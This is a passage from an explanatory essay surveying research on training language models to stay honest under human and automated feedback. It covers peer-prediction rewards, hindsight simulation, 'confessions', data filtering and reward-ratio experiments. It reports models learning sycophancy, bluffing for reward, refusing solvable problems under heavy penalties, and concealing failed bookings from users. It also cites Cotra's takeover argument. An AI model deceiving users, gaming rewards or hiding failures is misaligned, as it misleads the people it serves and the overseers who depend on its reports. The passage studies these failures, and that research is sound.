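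Mytsyk and colleagues treated 64 answers from one model as the respondents. They proved that an answer that merely follows the user gets a lower average reward than an honest one, provided the group is large enough and certain assumptions about how the answers arise hold. The proof doesn't show that training will make the model honest.

This approach targets premise 2, because no rater's false belief affects the reward. Before training, the model SmolLM3-3B changed 23% of its answers to 100 true-or-false questions when a user stated an opinion. After training, it changed 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers instead reduced changes to about 5%, so the label-free reward worked about as well on this measure.

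The method worked less well with other models. On the same test with an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 changed slightly more answers after training. Phi-3 changed fewer, but the automatic selection rule had chosen a version that gave the same answer whether or not the user stated an opinion. The researchers replaced it by hand with an earlier version, using the correct answers to judge which was sound. They trained each configuration only once, and all the models had 3 to 4 billion parameters.

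It is also unclear why the method worked. Rewarding only accurate predictions reduced sycophancy almost as much as the full score, even though that part of the score doesn't depend on the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues couldn't explain this. Rewarding only surprisingly common answers made the model collapse onto a single answer, with accuracy near 50%.

They then tried three related scoring rules. The one that gave larger rewards for rarer answers reduced sycophancy, but the other two, both versions of a rule that rewarded agreement with a peer, did not. They suggest that the larger rewards for rarer answers may explain the reduction, but acknowledge that the unsuccessful rules also gave noisier rewards.

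The researchers say that their reward would preserve a mistake if the model's beliefs were wrong. That makes it a poor way to teach facts, but compatible with keeping a model honest. If an already honest model always gave the same answer and correctly predicted that it would, every answer would score zero and training would leave the model unchanged. But the reward can't distinguish a group that always tells the truth from one that always reports the opposite of its belief, so it relies on the model starting out close to honest, as the thought experiment assumes.

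### Feedback after the consequences

Some false answers score well only because the rater has not yet seen the consequences. Someone wrongly told that their restaurant booking succeeded may rate the assistant highly right away, but not after arriving to find no table. *RLHS* (2025) reports a method that shows raters simulated future outcomes before they judge the answer. This also targets premise 2, since a rater who sees the results of a false answer has less reason to prefer it.

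In three simulated consulting tasks and in experiments with people, training on this feedback made the assistant significantly more useful than training on immediate reactions, while users remained highly satisfied. The assistant was also more useful on tasks outside its training. But usefulness isn't a direct measure of honesty, since a user can benefit from advice that the model doesn't believe.

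Hindsight is most likely to help where a falsehood causes a noticeable problem. It would do little for the Great Wall myth, because few people will act on it. *RLHS* also warns that a simple simulation may miss the effects of complicated, many-stage processes. If the simulation shows a good outcome where the real one would be bad, raters can still reward the wrong answer.

OpenAI tried a different approach, called "confessions", in late 2025. After answering, the model reports whether it did what it was supposed to do. This report is graded separately in training, so admitting a falsehood doesn't have to lower the score of the answer that contained it. This weakens premise 2 for the report, but the reward for the answer stays the same, so a model could learn to mislead the user and then admit it to its developers. The admission would help developers find the problem, but the user would still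 have received a false answer.

### Whether better ratings only move the errors

Cotra's argument about better-informed evaluators applies to all these remedies. Correcting the mistakes developers know about leaves in place the ones they still share with their evaluators. In *Appendices*, she expects AI takeover eventually if developers keep training more powerful models on human feedback and automated rewards, "even if we test for unintended behaviors and modify our training to eliminate them". She thinks avoiding it would require a different strategy.

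Williams and colleagues tried filtering their training data by using another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to reject harmful conversations even when the user had rated them highly. This often reduced bad behaviour. In the booking setting, it could stop the assistant from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, without mentioning the error. GPT-4o-mini was worse at detecting this, so training still rewarded the assistant for concealing the failure.

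In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the judge caught the obvious cases, and the filter removed much of the harmful material. The trained model still produced such material consistently, because it had learned from borderline conversations that the judge considered harmless.

This supports Cotra's claim that errors remain after an improvement, but the improvement may still have an effect. In Wen and colleagues' control, a correct reward produced a smaller increase in convincing wrong answers, though the dispute over their main experiment weakens this evidence. If the remaining mistakes are rare and hard to predict, false alarms could also keep lying from raising the model's reward.

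The remedies can also introduce new mistakes. For example, a confession grader can accept an incomplete confession. To decide whether a remedy protects honesty, developers would need to know how often the new mistakes reward false answers and whether the model can recognise those cases.

### Penalising honesty without a mistaken rater

Replacing people with an automatic checker doesn't guarantee that honesty gets the higher reward. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, the honest answer can get the lower reward even when the checker correctly judges all the evidence it receives. In their logic task, a model sees some facts and rules and says whether a conclusion follows. If the conclusion doesn't follow, the honest verdict must include a complete list of everything that does, and the bluff is to say that the conclusion follows. As in their programming task, a verified honest verdict gets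 a reward of r, while the bluff always gets b.

Honesty earns more points on average than bluffing when the ratio p · r / b is above 1, where p is now the share of the model's lists that are correct. When b is 1 and r is 1.39, bluffing earns 1 point on average. Honesty earns about 0.92 if 66% of the lists are correct and about 1.07 if 77% are correct, so these rewards favour honesty only for the more skilful model.

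Bottman and Oblomkov tested two models, one more skilful than the other. They began almost equally honest, giving the honest verdict 94.2% and 96.5% of the time. In three runs each, the less skilful model fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%, while the more skilful one ended between 78% and 82%. The more skilful model was a copy of the other with extra training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists. That training also made it more settled on cases where the conclusion did follow, so skill may not explain the whole difference.

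No rater in this experiment held a false belief. Bluffing won out over honesty because an honest verdict needed evidence, which the weaker model failed to provide about a third of the time, while a bluff needed none. Human raters could create the same imbalance without believing a myth. For example, a rater might ask for a source when a model denies that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, but accept the popular claim without one.

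The researchers created this imbalance deliberately to imitate software testing, where a failed test can prove that a program is wrong but passing tests don't prove that it is right. In the logic task, a checker can verify both verdicts, so developers could give no reward for an unsupported claim. Models trained this way stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest.

School mathematics provides another case, this time with a complete answer key. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. The model answered correctly 70.1% of the time when it attempted a problem, so its average score for answering was

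0.701 − 0.299 · λ

This falls below zero when λ is greater than about 2.3, and "I don't know" then scores higher. With a penalty of about 9 points, both training runs ended with the model claiming ignorance on nearly every problem, including many it could have solved. Every mark was correct, but the penalty for being wrong discouraged the model from answering.

At the start of training, a penalty of about 3 points also gave "I don't know" a higher average reward than answering, yet the model in that run kept answering. This may be because honest attempts can improve during training. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race in which the model must become good enough at the honest task before bluffing replaces honest attempts.

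To test this in the logic task, they compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the rate the model had earned before training. The lottery therefore gave the same average reward but no extra reward for improvement. In nine matched pairs where bluffing initially earned more reward, honesty collapsed in every lottery run. With the checker, five runs ended mostly honest, two ended in between, and two collapsed.

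In four of the checker runs, the honest verdict initially earned 95% as much reward as the bluff. Honesty first fell to between 6% and 48%, but the share of correct lists rose from 77% to about 87%. The honest verdict then earned about 7% more reward than the bluff, and honesty recovered to between 68% and 85%. A model with human raters might improve its explanations in a similar way if the raters could recognise the improvement and honest answers had not already become too rare. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test human raters, and their models had at most 3.8 billion parameters.

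Developers can't solve the problem simply by rewarding the honest verdict much more. In the programming task, when the reward for reporting a bug was initially twice the reward for calling the program correct, two models still recognised nearly 80% of correct programs after training. When it was three times as large, they caught most of the buggy programs but also rejected about half of the correct ones.
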